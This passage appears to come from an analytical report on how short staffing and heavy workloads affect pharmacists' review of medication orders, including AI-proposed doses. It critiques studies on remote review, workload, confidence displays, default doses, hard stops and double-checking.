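| Preferred drug or hospital drug list | 0 | 20.25 |
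| Everything else | 2 | 12.75 |
| Total | 15 | 98 |

About 40% of the later interventions were consultations or concerned which drug the hospital prefers. Most of those probably did not involve an error. The rise in dose interventions is more relevant. They went from one a week to about 14, which averages about two every three nights at each of the three hospitals.

Schneider also counted the two periods differently. For the earlier figure, he asked pharmacists about one week of phone calls and next-morning corrections, and for the later one he used four weeks of the company's records. The true increase was probably smaller than sixfold, because people forget phone calls and a company that sells interventions has a strong incentive to log every one. Interventions very likely did increase, though, since most of these orders previously had no review before the first dose. Schneider cites an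 evaluation by Garrelts and colleagues in which interventions rose by 42% after a group of hospitals introduced remote review. The rise may have been smaller there because those hospitals already had more review.

The cabinet records are less open to this problem. In the two weeks before the change, nurses took 2,361 drugs from the cabinets without a pharmacist's review. In two weeks afterwards they took 1,527, a fall of 35.3%. For high-risk drugs the number fell by almost half, from 228 to 123, which matters more to patients than the change in these drugs' share of overrides, from 9.6% to 8.0%. Schneider reports the fall in share as significant, but this holds only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09.

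After remote review made a pharmacist available at any hour, nurses still bypassed review about 109 times a day across the three hospitals. Schneider notes that remote review could in theory have ended these overrides. He didn't count all the orders, so the share that pharmacists reviewed is unknown, both before and after the change.

Among patients who received high-risk drugs by override, there were 37 errors in 227 charts before the change and five in 123 afterwards. In the charts Schneider screened for dose problems, which covered drugs such as vancomycin, heparin and digoxin, there were seven errors in 36 charts before and none in 20 after. These numbers are small. The drop is also slightly odd, because no pharmacist has reviewed an override order when the drug is given, so the remote pharmacists can't have corrected these orders in advance. Perhaps nurses phoned them first about anything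 doubtful and kept overrides for simpler cases. No patient came to serious harm in either period.

The hospitals' own pharmacists seem to have become less worried about patient safety while the pharmacy was closed. Their average response to a statement about that worry fell from 8.7 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale. Schneider's summary treats lower scores as lower satisfaction, which makes little sense for a statement about worry.

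### When a pharmacist has more orders

A pharmacist who verifies 200 orders in an eight-hour shift has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each, assuming no phone calls or breaks. At 400 orders, the pharmacist has 72 seconds, which is enough to compare a dose with a limit but hardly enough to look through several days of creatinine results or ask a nurse what a child weighs. If the pharmacist instead keeps checking at the old pace, the queue grows. Nurses then wait longer for drugs and have more reason to override the cabinet, so a heavy workload may lower coverage as well as the catch rate.

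The most specific figures come from a large hospital in Houston. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) counted 92 reported errors by 50 pharmacists who verified 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012. The rate was 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, or about one in 20,500. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* gives the results by workload. The last two columns of the table compare each workload band with the lightest, assuming that a typical shift had 150, 300 or 450 orders.

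| Orders verified per pharmacist per shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts | Errors, relative to the lightest band | Orders, relative to the lightest band (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 4.3 | 3 |

More orders lead to more errors per shift even if the pharmacist checks each order just as well, so the fourfold rise doesn't by itself show that checking got worse. Errors would also have to rise faster than orders. With these assumed midpoints they did, since the error rate per order would be about 60% higher in the middle band than in the lightest, and about 40% higher in the heaviest than in the lightest. But the bands are wide, and if light shifts typically had 100 orders and middle-band shifts 330, volume alone would explain the difference in errors between them.

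Gorbach's definition of a shift is also unclear. At 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, a pharmacist who verifies 300 orders a shift would make about 1.5 errors in 100 shifts, not the reported 8.44. The numbers fit if a shift means the whole pharmacy's shift. Three such shifts a day for a year is about 1,100 shifts, and 92 errors in 1,100 shifts is 8.4 per 100. On that reading, the total number of orders in a shift also depends on how many pharmacists were working. If the busiest shifts had more pharmacists, they had even more orders than the table assumes, and the error rate per order may not have risen.

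The count of 92 errors includes only those that somebody noticed and chose to report, so it is a poor basis for judging how safe order verification is. Kevin Garey, who supervised the research, told Pharmacy Times that his main impression was how safe it was overall. But Schneider cites a 1997 hospital study in which prescribers made 3.99 errors per 1,000 orders. At that rate, the Houston pharmacists would have received about 7,500 wrong orders in the year, and missing only 92 would mean catching nearly 99% of them. No group in the prescribing, dosing or pill-checking experiments did that well. The hospitals and definitions differ, but missing reports seem a more likely explanation for the low count than near-perfect checking.

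Under-reporting may be more common at higher workloads, since a pharmacist with 400 orders has less time to fill in a report than one with 150. If so, the true increase is steeper than the reported one. If under-reporting is equally common in all three workload bands, it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Most of the detected errors were minor. By the hospital's harm scores, about 19 of the 92 errors were near misses, 71 reached the patient without causing harm, and two caused harm. Wrong doses and wrong drugs were the most common types. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, 31 of the 50 pharmacists made at least one of the errors, so a few careless individuals don't explain them.

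*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) avoided the denominator problem by counting events per 10,000 prescriptions. Its data cover two large medical centres in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018, where about 394 pharmacists handled some 464,000 prescriptions a month. Pharmacists there must dispense without help from technicians, and each handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day. They sent doctors about 30 suggestions per 10,000 prescriptions.

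The rate of suggestions per prescription fell by about 2% for each extra prescription a pharmacist handled per day. Over the study years, the daily workload dropped from 53 prescriptions per pharmacist to 47, and suggestions rose by 12%, about what a 2% effect would produce. This is better evidence than Houston's that busy pharmacists check less thoroughly, because more prescriptions can't by themselves lower the rate of suggestions per prescription.

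Shao and colleagues also grouped the suggestions that doctors accepted by how much work they took. For each extra daily prescription, suggestions that followed a software alert, for instance about an allergy, fell by 4.4%. Suggestions made without an alert, which take the most time, fell by 2.9%. The researchers' example is adjusting an antibiotic dose for a patient's kidney function. Corrections of simple entry errors rose by 1.9%. Pharmacists under pressure seem to have kept fixing obvious mistakes but given up some of the slower work, including work prompted by software alerts.

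The pattern is much less consistent when the years are split. From 2016 to 2018, unprompted suggestions fell by only 0.5% per extra prescription, which is indistinguishable from no change. Corrections of entry errors rose with workload in the combined analysis but fell in both halves of the study. The overall link between workload and suggestions appears in both periods, but the split results don't support the idea that workload has no effect on the correction of simple errors.

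Fewer suggestions also don't necessarily mean more missed errors, because doctors may have prescribed better in some months than in others. During the same period, the hospitals improved their prescribing software, increased the number of pharmacists by 13%, and paid pharmacists up to 100 New Taiwan dollars (about $3.30) for each suggestion.

The figures on dispensing errors, where the patient gets something other than what the doctor prescribed, are harder to interpret. From 2012 to 2015, pharmacists reported fewer of these errors when they were busier. From 2016 to 2018, they reported slightly more when busier, about 0.9% for each extra daily prescription. It seems unlikely that overwork made pharmacists more accurate for four years and then stopped doing so. One of the two hospitals reported about 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other about one, although they had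 almost the same workload and used the same reporting system. A gap that large is probably due more to differences in reporting than in actual errors.

Pharmacies can also be short-staffed in the middle of the day. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school* describes an adult outpatient pharmacy in Trinidad and Tobago that served an average of 254 patients in eight hours, with at most four pharmacists dispensing. The queue was longest over lunch, when some pharmacists were away and nobody replaced them. At times more than 100 people were waiting. The outpatient pharmacy made errors in 2.6% of prescriptions, compared with 1.2% in the inpatient pharmacy. Different patients and procedures could explain some of the gap. The errors included wrong names and missing items as well as missing doses.

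Pharmacists are fairly sure that heavy workloads lead to errors. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, they blamed workload for most of the errors and near misses they described, saying it made them rush their checks. One wrote that most of the errors they remembered came from a time of "horrendous workloads". An older Texas survey, *Pharmacists' assessment of dispensing errors*, found that pharmacists who filled more orders per hour estimated a higher risk of error. These are opinions, and people who are unhappy with their workload may blame it for more than it causes. But pharmacists also know about errors that never appear in a reporting system.

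### Evenings, nights and the end of a shift

Reported errors don't peak at night, even though night shifts usually have the fewest staff. In Houston, according to Pharmacy Times, error rates were highest in the evening, lower during the day and lowest at night, and they were higher on weekdays than on weekends. Gorbach found the differences between shifts statistically significant (p = 0.021).

A hospital in South India shows a similar pattern, although its researchers describe it differently. *Pharmacist-Initiated Medication Error-Reporting and Monitoring Programme in a Developing Country Scenario* (Chalasani, Ramesh and Gurumurthy, 2018) covers 1,310 voluntary reports collected over three years, on every step from prescribing to giving the drug. It states that the night shift had the most errors, with 425, and the morning shift the fewest, with 407. That leaves 478 for the afternoon and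 early evening, which would make that the shift with the most. The night shift was also ten hours long and the other two were six, so each hour of the day accounted for about 68 reports in the morning, 80 in the afternoon and 43 at night.

Neither hospital's figures show that a wrong dose is less likely to get through at night. Doctors write fewer orders while patients are asleep, so there are fewer chances for error, and Chalasani and colleagues didn't record how many orders or doses each shift handled. Fewer people are also around at night to notice and report errors. Even a closed pharmacy would have a count of zero verification errors, because no pharmacists would be there to make them.

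*Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2019) looked at time of day in more detail. Pharmacists at a women and children's hospital in Xiamen, China, reviewed 150,611 outpatient prescriptions over three months in 2015 and found errors in 510 (0.34%). Yang and colleagues divided the working day into 15-minute slots and found no correlation between the error rate and the number of prescriptions each doctor wrote. The error rate was 0.32% when the workload was high and 0.35% when it was low.

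This study measured the workload of the doctors who wrote the prescriptions, not that of the pharmacists who checked them, so its result may not contradict the Taiwanese one. It also counted only the errors that the pharmacists caught. Suppose doctors get 0.40% of prescriptions wrong in a quiet period and pharmacists catch 85% of those errors. In a busy period, doctors get 0.50% wrong and pharmacists catch 68%. The recorded error rate would be 0.34% in both periods, although more than twice as many errors would reach patients in the busy one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pharmacists, who each reviewed about 60 prescriptions an hour, probably missed some errors.

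The doctors' error rate rose towards the end of the day, peaking between 5:15 and 5:30 p.m., when they were writing fewer prescriptions than earlier in the afternoon. Yang and colleagues suspect that doctors were relaxing or thinking about the journey home. They also mention an older study that found more patient-care errors at the end of both 8-hour and 12-hour shifts. If reviewers behave the same way, they could miss more errors in the last hour of a shift, even when the queue is short. The hospital's reviewing pharmacists swapped every hour to avoid tiredness, so the study can't show what happens to a pharmacist who reviews orders for eight hours without a break.

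Dose errors made up a quarter of the total (135 of 534), and 115 of them were typing mistakes, including 32 with the wrong unit. The prescribing system offered no default doses and ran no automatic checks. A tool that fills in the dose would prevent many of these typing mistakes but add errors of its own, so a tired reviewer would have to find a different mix of errors.

Weekend prescriptions had a lower error rate, 0.24% compared with 0.36% on weekdays. This could be because doctors prescribed more carefully at weekends or, as Yang and colleagues suggest, because some weekend reviewers came from other departments and were less familiar with the procedure for recording errors. These reviewers may have caught errors without recording them, or missed them. If a hospital fills gaps in the rota with unfamiliar staff, its recorded error rate could fall while its check gets worse.

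There is little direct evidence on how the reviewer's experience affects the check. In Houston, neither age nor years in practice had a statistically significant link with errors, but with 92 errors among 50 people, only a large difference would have been detectable. In Xiamen, the error rate was 0.30% for junior doctors' prescriptions and 0.37% for senior doctors'. That difference was not significant either, and seniors may well see more complicated patients. These figures measure how often people make errors, and a junior doctor who types carefully might still be worse at spotting a wrong dose proposed by software.

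Access to senior help could matter more than a few years of experience. In the simulated intensive care ward, junior doctors who didn't stop an unsafe AI dose themselves often asked for a second opinion. If they had had nobody to ask and had let those doses go ahead, 21 of every 100 unsafe doses would have got through instead of six. The difference of 15 is an upper limit on how many the help would stop, because a senior doctor might have let some of those doses through too. Senior help can also be in the building but hard to reach, as it was for the nurse at UCSF who thought of asking the busy head nurse about 38½ tablets.

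### Do warnings help busy doctors most?

Doctors with the most patients reportedly benefited most from software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, as we would expect if busy people check less. The finding comes from a study by Xiaodan Shao, Vivek Choudhary and Arnab Majumdar of Nanyang Business School in Singapore, published on 9 September 2026 and described in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (*अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, 2026). It covered about 1,700 doctors and 2.8 million prescriptions. When a doctor prescribed a new drug, the software compared it with those the patient was already taking.

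Amar Ujala's two articles on the study report its main result differently. The first reports that errors fell by 8.6%. The second, *डिजिटल साथी*, reports that doctors recognised and corrected 8.6% of potential errors in drug combinations. If "potential errors" means the combinations that the system flagged, doctors left more than 90% of them unchanged. That would not be unusual, because clinicians elsewhere also override most interaction alerts, often for good reasons. The first article's headline refers to 2.8 million corrected prescriptions, but that is the number the researchers analysed.

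The finding about busy doctors is plausible whichever figure is right. A doctor with a full waiting room is less likely to check a patient's whole drug list, so a warning is more useful. This finding and the New York clinic study, in which clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them per visit, could both be true, because a doctor can have many patients and still see few warnings for each. The newspaper also reports that doctors learned from earlier warnings and wrote new prescriptions more carefully, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had left the checking to the software.

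None of this is evidence about doses, because an interaction warning tells a doctor about a danger they had overlooked, whereas a dose-recommending tool gives them a number that may be wrong. The press reports don't cover what busy doctors did when the system failed to warn them. Medical students caught only 22% of mistakes when their alerts failed, even without time pressure. The doctors who gain most from correct warnings could also lose most when a warning is missing, because they do less checking of their own.

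### How much better would the tool have to be?

Since nobody has measured the catch rate for AI dose advice on a short-staffed night, the best anyone can do is try out assumed values. The calculation uses coverage and the catch rate:

wrong doses given = orders × error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

Suppose a tool proposes doses for 1,000 orders and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers check every order and catch 80% of the errors, they stop 16 and four get through.

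| Staffing | Coverage | Catch rate | Wrong doses given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 80% | 4 |
| Every order reviewed, but in a hurry | 100% | 60% | 8 |
| Half of the orders reviewed | 50% | 80% | 12 |
| Half of the orders reviewed, in a hurry | 50% | 60% | 14 |
| No review | 0% | – | 20 |

With half the coverage and a catch rate of 60%, 14 wrong doses get through, 3.5 times as many as with full staffing. To bring the number back down to four, the tool's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.57%.

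In this example, losing half the coverage does more damage than a 20-point drop in the catch rate, and it is harder to make up for. Even if the remaining reviewers caught every wrong dose they saw, ten would still get through among the orders nobody reviewed. A hospital that reviews only half its orders would therefore gain little from training its pharmacists to check more carefully, and more from having someone review the other half.

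Reduced coverage lets through the most additional errors at hospitals where the check is very good. If reviewers catch 95% of the wrong doses they check, one of the 20 gets through with full coverage and an average of 10.5 get through with half coverage. To compensate, the tool would have to make less than a tenth as many errors.

An average over the whole day can also hide when most wrong doses get through. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 orders come in during the day, when pharmacists review all of them and catch 80% of the errors, and 300 come in at night, when nobody reviews them. Of the 14 wrong doses ordered during the day, 2.8 get through, as do all six ordered at night. The hospital could truthfully report 70% coverage, even though about two-thirds of the wrong doses that reach patients would come from night orders.

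The formula assumes that a wrong order is as likely to be reviewed as any other. That may be too optimistic, because nurses override cabinets partly in emergencies, when doctors are also more likely to make mistakes. If pharmacists reviewed half of all orders but only 30% of the wrong ones, about 15 wrong doses would get through at a catch rate of 80%, instead of 12. The formula also leaves out bedside nurses. If they stopped a quarter of the wrong doses that reached them, every number in the table would fall by a quarter, but the tool would still have to make 3.5 times fewer errors. Nurses are often short of time on the same nights as pharmacists.

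A more accurate tool might also lower the catch rate, because reviewers have less reason to look for rare errors. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% with half the orders reviewed, the tool's error rate would have to be 0.5%, not 0.57%, to keep the number of wrong doses at four.

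## What helps a reviewer who has little time?

A hospital that can't put more pharmacists on a shift can still steer its reviewers towards the orders most likely to be wrong, and stop some wrong doses without a reviewer. Researchers have tested both kinds of measure, but seldom on dosing, and usually with participants who had no queue of orders waiting. It is unclear how much a queue would change the results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous, and suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

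### Showing how sure the model is

The group in Pakistan that gave physicians flawed GPT-4o advice has since tested a way to make physicians more careful with such advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. They were randomly assigned to see either the recommendations alone or the recommendations with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

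According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of a light. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, an average confidence of 70% would turn the light red, 95% would turn it orange, and only 100% from all three would turn it green.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different models and physicians. The result also comes from a preprint about diagnosis rather than dosing, and the interval includes effects too small to matter. Because the same physicians saw both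 cues, the trial can't show whether the traffic light helped or whether the reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy would have been enough on its own.

On a busy shift, such a signal could help a reviewer spend more time on the orders it flags. Suppose it marks 20 of the 400 orders in an eight-hour shift red. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each red order still has a minute for each of the other 380. Qazi's physicians had about 75 minutes for six cases, so nobody knows whether reviewers with a minute per order would use the signal to divide their time this way or simply approve everything that isn't red.

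### When the model is confidently wrong

A confidence signal flags an error only if the model gives the wrong answer a low confidence rating. For the 20 kg child whose weight is recorded as 44 kg, three LLMs could all calculate 15 mg/kg × 44 kg = 660 mg and rate that answer at 100%. The light would be green because the ratings depend on the recorded weight, which is wrong.

Using several models makes it easier to flag errors that differ from one model to another, such as the wrong opioid conversion ratios that Marton and colleagues found. A model might rate its own ratio highly every time, while models from two other companies would probably rate it lower. In the nudge trial, though, GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and was one of the three raters. The researchers had also inserted the errors deliberately, and GPT-5.1 may reject an inserted mistake more easily than one it would make itself. The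 lights could therefore be less accurate for the model's own errors than they were in the trial.

A confidence signal that shows green for a wrong dose could do more harm than no signal if the reviewer then checks less. Alerts would have helped the medical students in the prescribing experiment only if the software had flagged more than about 41% of mistakes, and a confidence signal probably has to meet a similar standard to be useful.

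The wording of an LLM's answer may also act as a confidence signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly. If so, persuasive wording could weaken the effect of a red light. UCSF has registered an experiment to test whether showing a 95% interval around an AI's prediction helps people diagnose correctly when half of the predictions are deliberately misleading. An interval has the same weakness as a traffic light, since an incorrect patient weight can produce a narrow interval around a wrong dose.

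In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) also measured how a confidence display changes pharmacists' trust in an AI model. The 30 pharmacists appear to be the same ones as in the pill-checking experiment by Lester and colleagues, in which the display had no clear effect on how many wrong approvals they caught. The display charted the probabilities from 50 slightly different predictions the model made for each image. The pharmacists rated their trust after every image.

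The half of the pharmacists who saw the chart ended up trusting the model more than the other half did (p = 0.04, although a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.07). Their trust rose more when the model approved a correct fill and fell more when it approved a wrong one, which is what a hospital would want. But their trust also fell when the model correctly rejected a misfill, perhaps because the chart made the rejection look like a guess. Among pharmacists without the chart, trust rose after a correct rejection.

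Higher trust is useful only if decisions also improve. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can raise trust even when a recommendation is wrong. The pharmacists also learned after every image whether the fill had been correct, which rarely happens in a hospital.

### Advice before or after the pharmacist decides

If people accept a suggestion partly because they saw it first, the software could withhold it until they have made their own decision. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, compared the two approaches with 50 US pharmacists, who again matched pills to reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 images without AI, 100 with the model's prediction on the screen from the start, and 100 in which a message asked them to confirm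 or change their decision only if it differed from the prediction.

Whether pharmacists saw the model's prediction before or after making their own decision had little effect on their trust overall. Whether the prediction was right mattered much more. A wrong prediction lowered trust by an average of 15.8 points out of 100, and a right one raised it by only 3.0. Kim and colleagues did report one significant effect of timing, which was that when the model wrongly rejected a good fill, trust fell by about 18 points if the rejection came after the pharmacist's decision and 16 if it was visible beforehand.

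The paper's counts cast doubt on that difference. Each pharmacist should have seen 16 good fills per condition that the model wrongly rejected, or about 800 across all pharmacists. The results list only 76 and 90 ratings for this outcome, and about 800 for the rarer one in which the model approved a wrong fill. If the labels for these two outcomes were swapped, a late false alarm reduced trust less than an early one (9.6 points compared with 12.8), which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

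By the same counts, the messages interrupted pharmacists on about 22% of images, and in roughly four out of five of those cases the pharmacist had been right and the model wrong. This was mostly because the researchers had again chosen images that the model often got wrong. At the model's normal accuracy of 98.5%, with pharmacists making as many mistakes as in the experiment, there would be about 63 interruptions per 1,000 images, 49 of them justified, which a hospital would probably find tolerable.

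The study measured trust, not whether pharmacists made better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments that measured performance, with conflicting results. Physicians in a study by Yin and colleagues diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice after making their own judgement. Veterinary radiologists in a study by Fogliato and colleagues did better when they saw the AI's findings first, and rarely changed their minds when they saw the findings later.

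Late advice doesn't save a short-staffed pharmacy any review time, because the pharmacist still does the whole check first. It might also work less well when pharmacists are in a hurry, because one who knows that a message will appear if something is wrong could glance at the order, click "accept" and wait for the message instead of first judging the order independently.

### Default doses

A safer default dose works at any hour without a reviewer. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, examined 46 months of outpatient prescriptions from a large hospital in China. When the hospital began to pre-fill the dose field with a conservative low dose, the rate of dose-range errors immediately fell by 39.3% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 58.1%). Listing the recommended routes first in the menu for the route of administration cut route errors by 46.3%.

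Dose errors then rose by about 0.9% a month. At that rate, they would be 11% higher after a year than just after the change, but still about a third below their level before the change.

The trend before the change is a bigger problem for the result. Wang's figures imply that dose errors were already falling by about 5% a month. If that fall had continued without the default, errors would have reached the same level after roughly eight months. The fall might have slowed, since errors can't keep falling by 5% a month for ever. The change in trend was not statistically significant for doses. Because the study covered only one hospital and had no comparison group, the immediate drop is much better established than any lasting benefit. Wang recommends reassessing defaults at scheduled intervals.

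A low default also shifts the risk toward underdosing, because some patients need more than the usual starting dose and a prescriber in a hurry may leave the low figure in place. An underdose within the permitted range wouldn't count as a dose-range error, so the 39.3% figure doesn't measure how often this happened. Such an underdose would matter little for a drug that doctors increase gradually, but a great deal for an antibiotic in a patient with sepsis.

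Prescribers do leave defaults unchanged when they shouldn't. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* describes an older analysis by Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority of 324 reported events involving default values. Of these, 200 were wrong-time errors and 71 wrong-dose errors. Failure to change the default was the most commonly reported cause, according to HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors*. In other cases, the software overwrote what the user had entered. These reports don't show how many errors the same defaults prevented.

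### Limits that nobody can override

A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order, though some hard stops let the user continue after a significant extra step, such as calling a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

Infusion pumps for newborns show how differently soft and hard limits work. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers pumps that had both kinds of limit from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 warnings about the soft maximum, or 79%. The hard maximum blocked 160 attempts, some at doses as much as 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of the blocked attempts and found that 15 were true discrepancies and the other five could have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly. If those 20 were typical, the hard limit stopped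 about 120 real errors in three years without a reviewer.

A hard limit on doses would also have stopped the 38½ tablets at UCSF, but it would have blocked the potassium that the child with Fanconi syndrome needed. A lower limit catches more errors but blocks more of the high doses that some patients need. Hospitals choose different thresholds, and *Descriptive analysis of prescription interception patterns*, a 2026 study of a Chinese outpatient system, warns that an order intercepted at one hospital may pass unchecked at another.

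A block can cause harm serious enough to end a trial. In 2006 and 2007, researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop for clinicians who ordered warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The stop targeted a drug interaction rather than a dose limit, but it works the same way. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

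The review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. The two groups had only 342 alerts in total, so there was more than one delay per 100 alerts. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, calls the delays clinically important.

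A hard limit makes sense for doses that almost no patient could need, but is difficult to defend just above the usual maximum. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study in which 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts led to 5.0 adverse drug events, while 100 appropriate ones led to 1.3. Blocking 100 inappropriate overrides might therefore prevent up to five injuries, but blocking 100 appropriate ones would make 100 patients wait for the right dose.

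Staffing also affects how safe a hard limit is. The limit blocks a wrong dose automatically, but a member of staff may have to override it when the blocked dose is correct. If an override requires a call to the pharmacy, the dose can't be released after the pharmacy closes unless someone else can authorise it at night.

### A second reviewer

In an independent double-check, a second person works out the dose without seeing the first person's answer. Someone who only reads through the finished calculation is likely to follow the same reasoning to the same mistake.

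The 2023 test of LLM drug regimens gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer helps. At least one pharmacist saw a life-threatening recommendation in three of the GPT-4 lists, but only eight of the 21 reviews of those lists (38%) reported one. If those eight were right, a randomly chosen pair of pharmacists would have caught the danger 52% to 65% of the time, depending on how the eight reports were distributed across the lists. That is clearly better than a single reviewer's 38%, but a pair would still have missed the danger at least a third of the time.

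Hospitals already use overlapping checks for some cancer drugs. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* found that pharmacists often intervened in chemotherapy orders, but only 14.9% of the interventions led to a correction, compared with 30% to 40% or more in earlier studies. Many of the interventions concerned small deviations from laboratory limits. The paper counted only one type of intervention, so the figures may not be comparable. Still, the result suggests that repeated checking can take up a lot of pharmacists' time on orders that don't need to change.

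Checking every order twice roughly doubles the work. At 2 minutes 24 seconds per check, 1,000 orders take 40 hours to check once and 80 hours to check twice. Without extra staff, the second check has to replace a first check of something else.

Suppose 600 orders arrive during a shift, 12 of them wrong, and two pharmacists can review 200 each. Each catches 80% of the errors in the orders they review. If they review different orders, they cover 400 and catch 6.4 of the 12 errors on average. If both review the same 200, they catch 96% of the errors in those orders, assuming their misses are unrelated, but only 3.8 of the 12 overall.

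With a catch rate of 80%, a first check has an 80% chance of catching a wrong order, while a second adds only 16 percentage points (80% of the 20% that remain). Checking a new order is therefore worth five times as much as rechecking one that has already been checked. With a catch rate of 50%, it is worth twice as much. On a short-staffed night, double-checking makes sense only for orders that are several times as likely to be wrong, or several times as harmful if they are. Chemotherapy orders may well meet that standard, but most orders won't.

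### Rules for short-staffed shifts

Hospitals could also adopt rules that take effect when staffing drops. The four described here are mainly proposals. Studies of ordinary pharmacy work and simulated prescribing are relevant to each one but weren't designed to test them.

One rule is to hold orders for high-alert drugs until a pharmacist reviews them, even when other drugs can go ahead without review. Locked dispensing cabinets already work roughly this way. If 30 of 300 night-time orders are for high-alert drugs, reviewing them takes about 72 minutes, which an on-call or remote pharmacist could manage. The hold needs an exception for emergencies, and staff will use it, as nurses in Schneider's three hospitals did even with remote pharmacists available. A list of high-alert drugs also misses some common errors. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* found a high error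 rate for digestive drugs, mostly because famotidine, an ordinary stomach drug, needs a lower dose when the kidneys are weak.

A hospital could instead limit how many orders each pharmacist reviews, and the study in Taiwan gives some idea of where a limit might help. If the number of suggestions per prescription fell by 2% for each extra daily prescription at every workload, a pharmacist's total suggestions would peak at about 50 prescriptions a day, close to the actual average workload. A pharmacist reviewing 70 prescriptions a day would make about 7% fewer suggestions than one reviewing 50, despite seeing 40% more prescriptions.

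This estimate is fragile, because a fall of 1% instead of 2% would move the peak to about 100. It is also based on suggestions, which are not the same as caught dose errors. If orders above the limit go to patients unreviewed, the limit improves the catch rate but reduces coverage. The limit would be most useful as a signal to call in another pharmacist, and would help little in a hospital with nobody to call.

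A more drastic rule is to switch off a tool's dose advice when nobody can review it. Whether patients would be safer depends on how often doctors choose a wrong dose without the tool. Doctors in the sepsis records did slightly worse than the AI Clinician would have done, which gives no reason to expect an improvement. Switching off ordinary dose warnings at night would probably make things worse, given the evidence that hospitals with CDS have fewer medication errors. A narrower rule would keep the warnings but stop the software from filling in a dose, so the prescriber has to choose one. Neither rule can cover services outside the hospital's control, such as those most hospitalists in the Atlanta survey used without their hospital's endorsement.

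The last proposal is to plant known errors among real orders and count how many the reviewers catch. Researchers planted errors throughout the simulations, and airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In a hospital, this would measure the catch rate on an actual night shift. If pharmacists caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. A hospital would need about 80 planted errors on day shifts and 80 on night shifts to reliably detect a drop from 80% by day to 60% at night. Reviewing all 160 would take pharmacists six to seven hours in total, spread over several months.

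The planted errors have to resemble the ones the tool makes, because almost any reviewer would catch a tenfold overdose. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate but could be good for patients. The orders should belong to invented patients, and if a pharmacist approves one, the system must cancel it before anyone prepares the drug.

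## Can software stand in for a missing reviewer?

A hospital with too few pharmacists could have software release low-risk orders automatically, so that pharmacists have more time for the rest, or have a second model check the orders. Utah is going further with a pilot in which an AI system may eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them.

### Approving low-risk orders automatically

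Some hospitals already use automatic approval, in which a rule releases orders that meet set conditions and sends the others to a person. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes rule-based software, made by a Beijing company, that compares each prescription with package inserts, guidelines and past prescriptions. If the software finds nothing wrong, the prescription goes straight to pricing and dispensing. It flags the rest at one of three levels. At the lowest, the doctor gets a notice but can issue the prescription unchanged.

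A hospital can also use software to pick out the orders that a pharmacist must see. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a study in which Jourdan and colleagues used a program called PHARMA to select high-risk and restricted drugs for review. They estimated that the reviews would have prevented 213 days in hospital over six months, 73 of them in intensive care, and saved €5.09 for every euro spent. The estimate presumably leaves out any harm from orders the program did not select.

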